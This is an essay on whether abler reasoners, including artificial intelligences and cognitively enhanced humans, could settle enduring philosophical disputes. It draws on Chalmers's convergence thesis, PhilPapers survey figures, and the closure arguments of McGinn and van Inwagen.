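# Whether More Capable Reasoners Would Resolve Longstanding Philosophical Disputes

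## Why the answer depends on what causes the disagreement

People have argued for centuries over a small number of central philosophical questions, such as how the mind relates to the body, whether we have free will, what makes an act right, whether there is a god, and how anyone knows that a world exists outside their own experience. People who have spent whole careers on these questions still give opposed answers.

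In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2009) observed that human intellects have produced every invention, scientific theory and philosophical idea so far. He thought human brain power was arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If that is also true of philosophy, people with better brains, or machines that outthink people, should get further with the big questions than anyone has yet.

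Whether more capable reasoners would resolve a philosophical dispute depends on why it has lasted. If philosophers disagree about free will because the arguments are too intricate for them, a better reasoner could work out who is right. If they disagree because they mean different things by "free", someone has to clarify the word, which people of ordinary ability can already do. And if there is no fact about which acts are free, no amount of ability will discover one.

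### How much agreement there has been

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) says that philosophy obviously makes progress, but thinks the better question is why it doesn't make more. His central thesis is that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions.

Convergence on an answer over some period is the increase in agreement on it between the start and the end. It is collective when it involves the whole community of philosophers and not only one person or school. It is large when it matches the convergence in the hard sciences (mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology) over the same period. The big questions are those that were big at the start of the period. A list of today's big questions would understate convergence, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big, so the list would leave out questions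 that philosophers had since settled.

For a number, Chalmers suggests a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement observed between pairs of respondents and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if people answer at random. Measuring agreement on one particular answer would require a modified version of alpha.

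Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first is the empirical claim that philosophers have not converged to a large degree on any answers to the big questions, true or false. The second is that if they have not converged to a large degree on any answers, they have not done so on the true ones. This is not quite a truism, because "large" means large by comparison with science. If scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers slowly approached the truth, philosophers could agree less than scientists overall but more on true answers. Chalmers sets this possibility aside because he thinks agreement in science is at least as likely to be on the truth as agreement in philosophy.

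Chalmers supports his empirical premise by comparing two sets of problems. In 1900 David Hilbert posed 23 mathematical problems. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in that book, and they have come close on almost none.

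The comparison is rough, because Hilbert was choosing targets, most of them problems that a proof could settle, while Russell was explaining standing questions to beginners. Still, Russell had not sought out hopeless cases. He wrote in the preface to *The Problems of Philosophy* that he had kept mainly to problems on which he could say something "positive and constructive". In his 1914 lectures, *Our Knowledge of the External World*, he complained that philosophy had achieved fewer results than any other branch of learning, but announced that this could now end. He thought that earlier philosophers had misconceived both the problems and the method, and that many of the traditional problems were insoluble with the means of knowledge that humans have.

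One objection to Chalmers is that physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all began as philosophy, so philosophy deserves credit for their successes. He replies that we can measure progress from 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated, and that the fields that separated later settled too small a share of the big questions to bring philosophy's progress level with that of science. Science also has big unsolved questions, such as the origin of life and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. These make the contrast with philosophy smaller, but it remains because many other big scientific questions have been answered.

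Chalmers also grants that philosophers have converged on many smaller matters, mostly by agreeing that a specific theory is wrong. His standard example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier described cases in which a person has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and most philosophers concluded that such a person does not have knowledge. Chalmers guesses that, on optimistic assumptions, 10 to 20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809, though nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809.

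### The PhilPapers surveys

Figures on what philosophers now believe come from two surveys that Chalmers ran with David Bourget through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. In November 2009 they sent thirty multiple-choice questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, mostly English-speaking and mostly in the analytic tradition, which emphasizes explicit argument. Of these, 931 replied, or about 47%. Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, or decline the options in several ways. Other people could also take part, and PhilPapers reports 3,226 respondents in all. In a separate exercise, 727 people tried to predict the results.

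Only one answer drew more than 80% support among the 931 respondents, namely that an external world exists and scepticism about it is mistaken. On 23 of the thirty questions, the leading answer had less than 60%. Some of the questions are specialist, but no answer reached 60% on mind, free will, knowledge or the foundations of ethics either.

Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey on a larger scale in October and November 2020. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, 23% of the 7,685 invited. It covers 100 questions, including the original thirty. Because the new group was much broader, they tracked change over time only among 648 respondents from 100 departments similar to those of 2009. The table gives the share of these groups who chose only the named answer, counting people who skipped the question in the total.

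| Question | Leading answer in 2009 | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists, and scepticism is mistaken | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| God | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Free will | Compatibilism: free will can exist even if earlier causes fix every event | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Mind | Physicalism: the mind is wholly physical | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Status of morality | Moral realism: there are objective moral truths | 56.4% | 59.9% |
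| Source of knowledge | Empiricism: knowledge rests mainly on experience | 35.0% | 33.0% |
| What makes acts right | Deontology: duties and rights can outweigh good results | 25.9% | 22.5% |

Five of the seven leading answers gained between one and four points in eleven years. Chance could produce changes that small between two samples of this size. Even if the rise in compatibilism is real and continued at the same pace, it would take about eighty more years to reach 90%.

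The largest shifts were on narrower questions, and they came mostly from views losing support. Bourget and Chalmers measure change by "swing", which is the change in an answer's share of respondents between the surveys, minus the average change across all answers to that question. The biggest swing, 7.5 points, was away from invariantism, the view that the standard for saying somebody "knows" something is the same in every context. The second biggest, 6.7 points, was toward non-classical logic, but its share rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%, while classical logic's fell from 51.6% to 39.8%. In both cases, most of the lost support went, on balance, to skipped questions and other answers rather than to a rival view.

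Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took both surveys. Most shifts were under two points, so individual philosophers seldom change their minds, and part of the change in the profession comes from younger members replacing older ones. Eleven years is a short time for these questions, and both surveys lean heavily toward one tradition. Testing Chalmers's thesis properly would require surveys from 1909 and 1809, with matching ones of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and those do not exist.

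The wider 2020 group was, if anything, more divided. On the mind, 52% favored physicalism and 32% rejected it. When respondents could endorse more than one theory of right action, 37% chose virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism (the view that only results matter). Yet 82% of those who answered a question about abortion in the first trimester called it permissible, so philosophers can evidently agree on a practical verdict while disagreeing about the principle that would justify it. Some 24% of respondents to another question still accepted or leaned toward the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, even though its rejection after Gettier is a stock example of philosophical consensus.

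### What "more capable" and "resolve" could mean

Reasoners can outdo present philosophers by being faster, more numerous, or better, and each advantage would help in a different way. The distinction comes from Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, as summarised in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that it is at least as fast as a typical human mind.

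Faster thinking would help if the big questions only need more time. A philosopher who thought a thousand times faster would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks. Adding people helps when they can split a task into pieces and work on them in parallel. The essay *are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of a company designing every part of a smartphone at once, and points out that no number of people working together will program an operating system in one minute. Much philosophical work does divide up well, such as tracing the consequences of every variant of a theory, but there is no obvious way to divide the work of deciding which of two plausible premises to give up. Many people have also already worked on philosophy, including thousands of professionals in the English-speaking world alone.

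Most people imagine an artificial philosopher as one that thinks better, not just faster. The distinction is blurry in theory, because a person with enough paper and enough centuries could carry out every step of any computer program by hand. In practice nobody lives that long, and a reasoner who can keep an entire argument in mind at once may notice things a slow one never would.

"Resolve" is just as ambiguous. It might mean that one reasoner comes to know the answer, that a community comes to agree on the true answer, or that somebody dissolves the question by showing that it has no answer or rests on a confusion. A machine could do the first without changing anyone else's view.

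Chalmers thinks a good argument can give one person knowledge even when that person's peers reject it. He writes that no number of colleagues who denied the existence of consciousness would undermine his knowledge that he is conscious. But a community cannot claim to know an answer collectively if its experts seriously disagree about it, whatever some of its members know. Agreement is not enough either, since a whole profession can agree on something false. Resolving a question therefore also requires somebody to reach the truth about it, or to show that there was no truth of the kind people were looking for.

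### Seven explanations of slow progress

The most immediate reason why philosophers do not converge is that their arguments rarely compel anyone, because opponents can nearly always reject a premise without much cost. Chalmers regards this premise deniability as close to a description of the trouble, and he looks for something deeper. He considers seven explanations:

1. **Disciplinary speciation.** When people find a method that settles a philosophical question, the question moves to a new discipline, and philosophy keeps whatever nobody has settled.
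2. **Anti-realism.** In some fields, perhaps including ethics, there is no objective truth to draw opinions together.
3. **Verbal disputes.** Opponents use a key word in different senses, and each is right in his or her own sense.
4. **Distance from data.** Philosophical claims lie further from clear observations than scientific ones do.
5. **Sociology.** Training, careers, loyalty to a school and rewards for dissent keep philosophers apart.
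6. **Psychology.** Something about human minds, or about the minds of philosophers, stops them from recognising the truth.
7. **Evolution.** Natural selection did not favour philosophical ability among our ancestors.

Chalmers finds some merit in each explanation but objects to most of them. Philosophers like speciation best, but psychology left philosophy without settling how mind relates to body, and speciation doesn't explain why that question in particular remains open. Philosophy works far from direct observation, but so do physics and the history of the distant past, and researchers in those fields still come to agree. Sociology alone probably can't explain why the human genome project succeeded while the mind–body problem remains unsolved. As for the evolutionary explanation, our ancestors weren't selected for abstract mathematics either, yet people turned out to be good at it.

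He concludes that all seven may be partly correct but that even together they fall short. A full explanation would need to combine an account of what is special about philosophical questions with an account of why creatures like us get stuck on them. He compares the pair to a lock and a key that does not quite fit. In the list of his *papers on metaphilosophy*, he says it is still an open question why philosophy lags behind the sciences.

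### What each diagnosis predicts

For the purpose of forecasting what abler reasoners would do, some of the seven belong together. Psychology and evolution both come down to limits of the human mind. Distance from data covers two separate troubles, a lack of relevant facts and a lack of any way to check an answer. Social pressures act on scientists too, so they probably make other causes worse more than they explain the gap. Speciation describes where settled questions go and makes no forecast about the rest. The diagnoses that do make a forecast are these:

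| Cause of the disagreement | What greater ability would change | What we should then observe |
|---|---|---|
| Human minds are too limited | Better reasoning would reach the answers; speed and numbers would help only if the shortage is of time or labour | Little progress below some level of ability, then agreement among reasoners above it |
| Premise deniability | Better reasoners might find premises that nobody can comfortably reject; failing that, they would improve the arguments on every side | Without such premises, more elaborate versions of the same rival views |
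| Missing facts | Abler reasoners would get the facts sooner, by experiment as much as by thought | Disagreement shrinks after discoveries and hardly moves after new arguments |
| No fact to find (anti-realism) | Nothing on the question itself; at most, abler reasoners would show that it has no answer | Able reasoners with different starting attitudes stay apart, and those who agree already shared attitudes |
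| Confusion over words | Quicker sorting of the different senses, which people can also do unaided | Disputes shrink or vanish once the parties stop using the contested word |
| Answers that nobody can check | More and better arguments, with no independent signal (feedback) of which are right | Abler reasoners advance fast in checkable fields such as mathematics and much more slowly in philosophy |

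The record so far does little to choose between these rows. Each of them leads one to expect what the surveys found: long disagreement among intelligent people with small drifts in opinion. The logic is that of ordinary probability. If A and B are two diagnoses and E is the evidence, then

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The last factor compares how strongly each diagnosis would lead one to expect the evidence. When both predict lasting disagreement about equally well, that factor is close to 1, so seeing the disagreement barely changes the odds between them. Another century of failure to agree by people of present ability would not help much either. Telling the diagnoses apart requires comparing abler people with less able ones, the same dispute before and after somebody clarifies its vocabulary, or the same reasoner on questions with and without a checkable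 answer.

The cause of disagreement may also differ from question to question. Chalmers has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics, believes that debates over free will are to a significant extent verbal, and finds it quite implausible that the mind–body debate is verbal. He suspects that many of the hardest disputes persist because people reason imperfectly about questions that an ideal reasoner, who made no mistakes and had unlimited time and memory, could answer. This suspicion rests on his contested scrutability thesis. If that thesis is true, greater reasoning ability might end the dispute over mind and body but do much less to resolve the one over morality.

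On this basis, Chalmers takes the prospect of superhuman philosophers seriously. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen have argued that humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Chalmers writes that even if they are right, people could raise their own intelligence, or build artificial beings smarter than themselves, which would build smarter ones still. Such an intelligence explosion might produce "creatures who could finally answer the big philosophical questions". This would improve the quality of reasoning, which would be enough for the questions where poor reasoning is the obstacle.

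Chalmers does not claim that resolving these disputes requires reasoners more capable than humans. If McGinn and van Inwagen are wrong to think the answers are beyond human reach, humans might find them unaided, through new methods, more discipline and perhaps a conceptual revolution or two. Chalmers sees no strong reason at present to favour either possibility and counts this as another big unanswered question. In the meantime, he advises philosophers to work on the assumption that humans can answer the questions.

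## The view that human minds are too limited

In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), McGinn argues that human minds have the wrong structure to answer certain central questions. Peter van Inwagen argues that humans are probably not intelligent enough. If van Inwagen is right, a more intelligent mind like ours could succeed where we fail, whereas McGinn's view implies that success would take a mind with a different structure, however powerful ours became.

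### McGinn's transcendental naturalism

McGinn calls his position transcendental naturalism. It is naturalist because he holds that consciousness, free will and the other things that puzzle philosophers are ordinary parts of nature, and transcendental because he thinks their explanation lies beyond human thought. He compares our failures in philosophy to our inability to fly unaided, which is due to the limits of our bodies and not to anything strange about flight.

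McGinn takes the distinction between problems and mysteries from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A problem, for a given kind of creature, is a question its mind can in principle answer. A mystery is a question with an equally ordinary answer that its mind cannot reach. The same question can therefore be a problem for one species and a mystery for another, and two species could even have each other's problems as their mysteries. McGinn sets aside "illusions", which are questions that rest on a mistake, and "issues", which are questions, such as those of ethics and politics, that no scientific theory could answer. His diagnosis covers consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge, but not what makes acts right.

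To show how a mystery would seem to those who cannot solve it, McGinn imagines creatures who cannot form the idea of a gap inside an object. They understand the space between two stones but think of each stone as continuous. They wonder how anyone can divide or compress a solid thing, because they cannot conceive of the answer, which is that solids consist of particles with space between them. They would find division a deep philosophical puzzle, and some might call it a miracle, although it is elementary science to us.

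A mind can be limited in two degrees. It has a bias against a subject that suits none of its special talents, though it may still make slow progress by an indirect route. For instance, an adult could treat an invented language that no child would pick up naturally as a scientific puzzle and work out its grammar. A mind suffers cognitive closure if no combination of its abilities can reach the answer. McGinn leans toward closure, but he says much of his argument fits either reading. Extra time, extra people or better tools might overcome a bias, but they could not overcome closure.

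McGinn supports his view with biology. He thinks conscious reasoning helped our ancestors mainly by making them flexible, since creatures that can revise their beliefs can adapt when their surroundings change. That function gives no reason to expect a talent for philosophy. Chalmers points out that the same could be said of mathematics, but McGinn thinks we can at least sketch how everyday awareness of objects in space grew into physics, as people refined concepts they already had. He sees no similar path from our everyday understanding of minds to a theory of consciousness.

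### How McGinn thinks human understanding works

McGinn's CALM conjecture is a guess about how the workings of human reason might limit it. CALM stands for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". According to the conjecture, people understand a subject when they can break it into simple elements and see how rules for combining those elements produce everything else in it.

Physics fits this pattern, with particles that combine into larger bodies under laws. Grammar fits it too, with words that combine into sentences, as does geometry, with points, lines and planes. McGinn suspects that we think this way because our senses present the world as objects laid out in space. He conjectures that the subjects that puzzle philosophers do not fit the pattern, and that we keep applying it to them anyway.

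He adds three features of conscious reasoning that might also limit us. It deals with roughly one thing at a time, it is slow compared with computers, and it stays close to how things appear to the senses. A machine could easily avoid the first two. Whether it would avoid the third, or the CALM pattern, depends on how it forms its concepts.

### The case of consciousness

McGinn's central example is how consciousness arises from the brain. No single nerve cell is conscious, yet many of them working together somehow produce our experiences of pain, colour and sound. According to McGinn, philosophers respond to such puzzles in four ways, whose initials spell DIME.

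| Response | What its supporters claim about consciousness | McGinn's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticate | It is really something familiar, such as a physical state of the brain | This leaves out what experience is like; we can imagine a creature that fits the description and feels nothing |
| Irreducible | It is a basic fact, and its link to the brain has no explanation | It can hardly be an accident that brains produce experience and kidneys do not |
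| Magic | It comes from a soul or some other supernatural source | It is unclear what this claim even means |
| Eliminate | There is no such thing | It denies what each of us finds in our own case |

Each response gains supporters when the others fail. Someone who gives up on domesticating consciousness declares it irreducible. An irreducible fact with no explanation begins to look like magic, and someone who rejects magic may decide that consciousness does not exist. Since that is hard to believe, domestication becomes attractive again. McGinn finds the same cycle in the debate over free will, where some philosophers say a free choice is one that the person's own desires cause, while others conclude that nobody is ever free.

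His own view, which he thinks offers a way out, is that consciousness exists and has a natural explanation that we cannot discover. We can see why water is liquid once we know how its molecules move past one another, because the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts. But a complete list of which nerve cells fired, and when, would not show why pain hurts.

Introspection (awareness of our own mental states) gives little help, because we can observe our own pain in only one way and from one angle. We can look at a chair from many angles and also touch it, and this varied evidence is part of what makes a science of physical objects possible. McGinn compares introspection to studying a chair by sight alone, with one's eyes fixed two inches from one of its arms.

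### Why a different mind could succeed

McGinn attributes the difficulty to the limits of human minds, so he has no reason to think that every mind would share it. He quotes Chomsky's suggestion that a Martian scientist might find the problem of free will trivial and wonder why humans keep missing the solution. For a species with the right concepts, the answer to the mind–body question would be ordinary science. Such a species might not have a separate subject called philosophy, and it might struggle with physics. In his notes, however, McGinn allows that there may be questions that no possible mind could answer.

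McGinn even suggests that the answers may already exist inside us in a form we cannot consciously read. Genes guide the construction of a conscious brain, and the brain monitors and adjusts its own activity, so he infers that both carry information about how consciousness and the brain are connected. This inference seems too quick, because genes could specify the right proteins without containing any account of why the finished brain is conscious, just as a cook can follow a bread recipe without knowing the chemistry of yeast. McGinn concedes in a note that genes could work this way, though he prefers to describe them as carrying the information.

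McGinn acknowledges that no single experiment could establish transcendental naturalism. He asks readers to imagine philosophy a million years from now, with every other subject finished and philosophers still divided among the same four responses. He thinks his view would then seem obvious, and since he expects that future, he thinks we should accept the view now. But the rival diagnoses also predict a long deadlock, so even if his forecast came true, it would do little to support his diagnosis over the others.

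### Two objections to McGinn

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two senses of "understand". People can understand something by having an accurate theory of it, or understand a theory by finding it intuitive. Either can occur without the other. Ptolemy's theory that the sun and planets circle the earth is easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics describes small particles very accurately, but its idea that a particle can be in two places at once may never make intuitive sense to anyone.

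Vlerick and Boudry argue that most of McGinn's evidence concerns the second kind of understanding. He describes heads spinning, bizarre theories looming, and a feeling of intense confusion. These reports may show that we would find the true theory of consciousness baffling, but not that scientists could never discover it. To show that, they say, McGinn would have to rule out every future scientific theory, and he barely discusses current research on the brain. They claim only to have shown that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind can reach everything.

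McGinn has a partial defence. In a note, he distinguishes subjects for which we have a good theory with a puzzling element, such as Newton's theory of gravity, from subjects for which we cannot even formulate an explanatory theory, and he puts consciousness in the second group. Quantum mechanics is then a poor parallel to consciousness, because physicists had equations that worked while they argued about what the equations meant. But the comparison still damages the CALM conjecture. McGinn himself writes that quantum physics is hard to understand just because it does not fit the CALM pattern. Physicists found the theory anyway, so a subject's failure to fit the pattern is not enough to prevent us from finding a true theory of it.

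In *Mysteries and Scandals*, Pérez (2005) objects to each step of the argument. She argues that the failure of the four DIME responses so far does not prove that no response will work, and that science has answered some questions that philosophers used to ask, such as what the physical world is ultimately made of. She also considers transcendental naturalism another philosophical response to the mind–body problem, as open to doubt as the rest.

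Pérez mainly targets McGinn's picture of the mind as a set of modules, or specialised mental organs. McGinn reasons that one module supplies our everyday concepts of mind, and that the separate faculty we use for theorising may be unable to make sense of concepts from another module. Pérez replies that if our everyday ideas about physical objects and our command of language also come from modules, the same reasoning implies that physics and linguistics should be impossible too. But people have built successful theories in both fields by introducing new concepts, so McGinn needs to explain why they could not do the same for the mind.

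McGinn's explanation is the CALM conjecture, which says that people understand things by taking them apart and putting them back together by rules, and that this works for matter and grammar but not for consciousness. Pérez points out that he never shows that people can think only in this way. She also finds no support for such a reasoning faculty in the two leading accounts of mental modules she examines, by Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker, even though Pinker agrees with McGinn about philosophy. Mental modules alone therefore do not establish McGinn's view, and the conjecture he adds to them is unproven.

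### Van Inwagen's argument from levels of intelligence

Van Inwagen's argument does not depend on a theory of modules or of how people think. It assumes that intelligence comes in degrees, and that there is some lowest degree at which a species could settle the big questions. We did not evolve to reach that level, so it could lie anywhere. It probably does not lie far below ours, because philosophers would then have settled the questions long ago. If it lies at or slightly below ours, we are just clever enough to succeed but have not done so yet, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The level therefore probably lies above ours.

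Chalmers replies that there may be a threshold at which a species first becomes able to reason about any subject, and that a species past it can perhaps answer philosophical questions if it works at them for long enough. The first species on Earth to cross this threshold would be just above it, able to ask the big questions but still working on them. If humans are that species, it is no coincidence that we are close to the level needed to answer them.

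Invented numbers show how much depends on this dispute. Put intelligence on a scale from 0 to 100, with humans at 50. Before looking at the history of philosophy, suppose that the needed level is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Now rule out every level below 45, on the ground that we would already have succeeded. That leaves 55 points, of which 50 lie above us:

P(needed level is above us) = 50 / 55 ≈ 91%

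We can represent Chalmers's threshold by putting a quarter of the starting probability on the band from 45 to 50 and spreading the rest evenly over the whole scale. The band then holds 28.75% (25% plus one twentieth of the remaining 75%), and the levels above us hold 37.5%. After we rule out the levels below 45, the chance that the needed level is above us is 37.5 / 66.25, or about 57%.

Both calculations assume that some level of intelligence would be enough, which the other diagnoses give reasons to doubt. If we return to the even spread but first give 30% to the possibility that no level suffices, perhaps because the question has no answer, the levels above us hold 35% and the band from 45 to 50 holds 3.5%. These three shares total 68.5%, and dividing each by that total gives the third row below. The last column shows the chance that a reasoner at 75, halfway between humans and the top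 of the scale, could answer the questions.

| Starting assumption | No level suffices | Needed level is above humans | Within human reach | Within reach of a reasoner at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 100 | 0% | 91% | 9% | 55% |
| Extra weight on a threshold near humans | 0% | 57% | 43% | 72% |
| Even spread, with 30% for "no level suffices" | 44% | 51% | 5% | 31% |

The threshold assumption is more favorable to both humans and abler reasoners, because it puts more of the possible levels within reach of both. In the third row, human failure raises the chance that the answer lies above us from 35% to 51%, but it also raises the chance that no level suffices from 30% to 44%. The odds between these two possibilities remain 7 to 6. Philosophers' lack of success is evidence that the answers are not within easy reach, but it doesn't help us tell whether a better mind would find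 them.

The cut-off of 45 may also be too high, because few people worked on philosophy full time until recently and Chalmers thinks new methods might still help. If our failure ruled out only levels below 30, the figure in the first row would fall from 91% to 71%.

Van Inwagen treats intelligence as a single quantity that a species has more or less of. But McGinn imagines one species that finds physics easy and philosophy impossible, and another for which the reverse is true. No single number would rank these two species. If McGinn is right, making a reasoner better at what humans already do well might not bring it any closer to answering philosophical questions.

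### Proposals to enhance philosophers

The philosopher Mark Walker starts from the gap between philosophy's aim, the truth about the big questions, and what philosophers seem able to achieve. One way to close the gap is to lower the aim, for example by settling for the analysis of our own concepts. Walker instead favours keeping the aim and raising the abilities of those who pursue it, which he calls inflationism. He proposes using technology to create beings with greater intellectual powers than ours, who could then carry on the work of philosophy.

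Philippe Verdoux similarly argues that two limits built into the human mind have helped hold philosophy back. He argues that technology could in principle remove both, through radical cognitive enhancement (large improvements to human mental abilities by technical means) and artificial intelligence.

How promising enhancement is depends on which limit applies. If van Inwagen is right, any real gain in general intelligence improves the odds, even if the enhancers do not understand what philosophers are missing. In the first row of the table, raising a person from 50 to 60 would increase the chance of success from 9% to 27%. If the limit is a bias of the kind McGinn describes, better memory and faster thinking might be enough to complete a slow, indirect method.

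Closure of the kind McGinn favours is harder to remedy, because anyone trying to enhance us would have to supply a way of forming concepts that we lack and cannot identify. McGinn mentions "intellectual prostheses" and "substantial cerebral enhancement" as ways we might reach philosophical truth, but he doubts that anyone could overcome our limits without reshaping the human mind entirely. He also wonders whether we would want to, since the character of human art and personal relationships may depend on the same limits that make us bad at philosophy. He writes that if Satan offered to trade our nature for philosophical talent, we would be wise to hesitate.

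Building an artificial philosopher would avoid that sacrifice, since it would leave human nature as it is. Its designers would still not know what abilities to give it, but they could try many designs, and they would not have to keep the parts of a mind that evolved for other purposes.

### Whether AI would have limits of its own

A mind without human limits may have other limits. Chomsky, whom McGinn quotes with approval, argues that a creature that is good at some problems must be unable to solve others, and that a mind equally suited to every problem would handle all of them badly. McGinn likewise suggests in his 1993 book that our weakness in philosophy probably comes from our strengths elsewhere. On this account, an artificial reasoner that excels at mathematics and programming would also be unable to solve some problems, which might or might not include the questions we care about.

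In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn changes his explanation of closure. He now finds it far from obvious why being good at one kind of knowledge should make a creature bad at another, and points out that some animals do have eyes in the back of the head. He thinks closure more likely arises because mental abilities use energy and natural selection does not favor knowledge that is useless for survival. Omniscience would then take too much energy for animals, but would not be impossible in itself.

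The essay is about living things, and the economic explanation does not carry over neatly to machines. Engineers also have budgets, but they can spend them on abilities that would never help an animal survive, and they can keep adding capacity as long as somebody pays. Artificial minds could escape much of closure if scarcity causes it, but if every strength brings a weakness, they could only exchange our blind spots for different ones. That would still be useful, because humans and machines could each answer some questions that the other can't.

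Present AI systems may also share some of our conceptual gaps. Developers train language models largely on human writing, which contains the concepts that humans have formed. If answering the mind–body question requires a concept that no human can form, that concept will not appear in human writing, and a model would have to invent it. This may be possible, since physicists have invented concepts far removed from everyday experience, but training on human text does not guarantee it.

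In the same essay, McGinn raises a more specific worry about experience. He cites Bertrand Russell's principle that we understand a proposition only if we are directly acquainted with everything that makes it up. Russell held that we know colours and sensations by acquaintance. On this principle, a person blind from birth could not understand a statement about red in the way a sighted person does. McGinn adds that nobody can convey in words what pain is like to someone who has never felt any.

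Applied to a machine, the argument runs as follows:

1. To understand a claim about what an experience is like, a mind must have had an experience of that kind or one close to it.
2. Questions about consciousness, and about why pain is bad, turn on what experiences are like.
3. An artificial reasoner may have no experiences at all.
4. If so, it could not understand these questions properly, however well it reasoned, and so could not answer them.

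Step 3 is hard to confirm or rule out because philosophers disagree about which physical systems have experiences, and that disagreement is part of the mind–body question. A designer who wanted an artificial reasoner to understand consciousness might therefore be unable to tell whether the reasoner had the experience that the argument requires.

Others can resist step 1. Even on Russell's view, we can think about something we have never encountered through a description, such as "the colour of ripe tomatoes". People blind from birth can learn that red is more like orange than like green, and people born unable to feel pain can learn that pain is bad from other people's behaviour and reports. Vlerick and Boudry, writing about humans, give further grounds for this reply. If a scientist can have an accurate theory without an intuitive grasp of it, a machine might have an accurate theory of pain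 without knowing how pain feels.

McGinn gives a reason to think that a mind without experience could have an advantage in explaining consciousness. He suspects that human reason may fail at this partly because it is conscious, and so limited to one narrow way of observing the mind. To reach the answers, he writes, "we need less conscious reason not more". He is referring to the genes and the unconscious parts of the brain, and his suggestion depends on the doubtful claim that those systems already contain the answers. Still, it shows that his view gives no reason to expect that a mind must be conscious to explain consciousness.

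These replies work best where the reasoner can take the facts about experience on trust and only has to explain them, and are weaker where those facts are in dispute. Philosophers who deny that consciousness exists say that people are mistaken about their own inner lives, while others think they can refute this by attending to their own experience. A reasoner without experience would have to settle this dispute from human testimony alone. It might treat the testimony as evidence of something real, as astronomers treat readings from an instrument, or it might find it simpler to explain why people would say such things even if consciousness did not exist. Greater skill in building theories would help it develop either account but not choose between them.

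The same difficulty arises for the badness of pain. A reasoner that had never felt pain could work out which events people describe as painful, how strongly they try to avoid them and what they would give up to make them stop. If the badness of pain consists in facts like these, the reasoner is missing nothing. But if people know that pain is bad because of how it feels, the reasoner would have to rely on them for that premise.

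## Whether abler people agree more about philosophy

McGinn and van Inwagen suspect that no human can reach the answers, so comparing humans with one another cannot refute them. A milder form of their view is easier to test. If philosophers disagree because they make mistakes that a better reasoner would avoid, abler or better-informed philosophers should agree more with one another. Philosophical ability has no accepted measure, so researchers use stand-ins such as specialist knowledge or scores on a test of careful thinking.

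### Specialists and other philosophers

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) matched each question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey with at least one area of specialisation, then compared the answers of respondents who specialised in those areas with everybody else's. They counted only people who chose one of the listed answers, so their percentages are higher than figures that include the undecided. With a hundred questions, about five differences would look statistically significant by chance, but several dozen did.

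Specialists can differ from other philosophers by agreeing more among themselves or by favouring a different answer. To tell these apart, suppose that a share p of a group gives a certain answer. The chance that two members picked at random are on the same side, both giving that answer or both not giving it, is

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 100% when everyone agrees and 50% when the group splits evenly. The table applies it to some of the survey's results.

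| Answer | Specialists in | Share of specialists | Share of others | Two specialists agree | Two others agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race is a social category | Gender, race and sexuality | 96.2% | 71.5% | 93% | 59% |
| Newcomb's problem: take both boxes | Decision theory | 77.3% | 53.9% | 65% | 50% |
| Beauty and other aesthetic value is objective | Aesthetics | 75.0% | 52.6% | 63% | 50% |
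| The mind is wholly physical | Philosophy of mind | 66.6% | 60.8% | 56% | 52% |
| Abstract objects, such as numbers, exist | Metaphysics | 64.2% | 43.2% | 54% | 51% |
| God exists | Philosophy of religion | 77.8% | 17.0% | 65% | 72% |
| Classical logic is correct | Logic | 54.3% | 73.2% | 50% | 61% |
| The standard for "knowing" varies with context | Epistemology | 49.8% | 71.3% | 50% | 59% |

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if he expected you to leave the second one. Most decision theorists, who study rational choice, say you should take both, while other philosophers are split almost evenly.

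Specialists agree much more than other philosophers on race, Newcomb's problem and aesthetic value, but only slightly more on the mind. Logicians and epistemologists (who study knowledge) agree less than their colleagues, probably because they know more objections to the popular view. Specialists do not differ significantly from other philosophers on free will or on whether there are objective moral truths.

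Philosophers of religion are the clearest case of a group with a different majority view. Most of them believe in God and most other philosophers do not, though the two groups are about equally united. Philosophers of religion are also much more likely to credit design for the way the constants of physics seem to suit life (73.7%, against 12.5% of others). This is hardly separate evidence, because belief in design and belief in God are closely correlated across the whole survey (0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match).

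Religious people may simply be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion. If studying the subject changed nobody's mind, the odds of specialising in it would have to be about 17 times as high for a believer as for an atheist:

(77.8 / 22.2) / (17.0 / 83.0) ≈ 17

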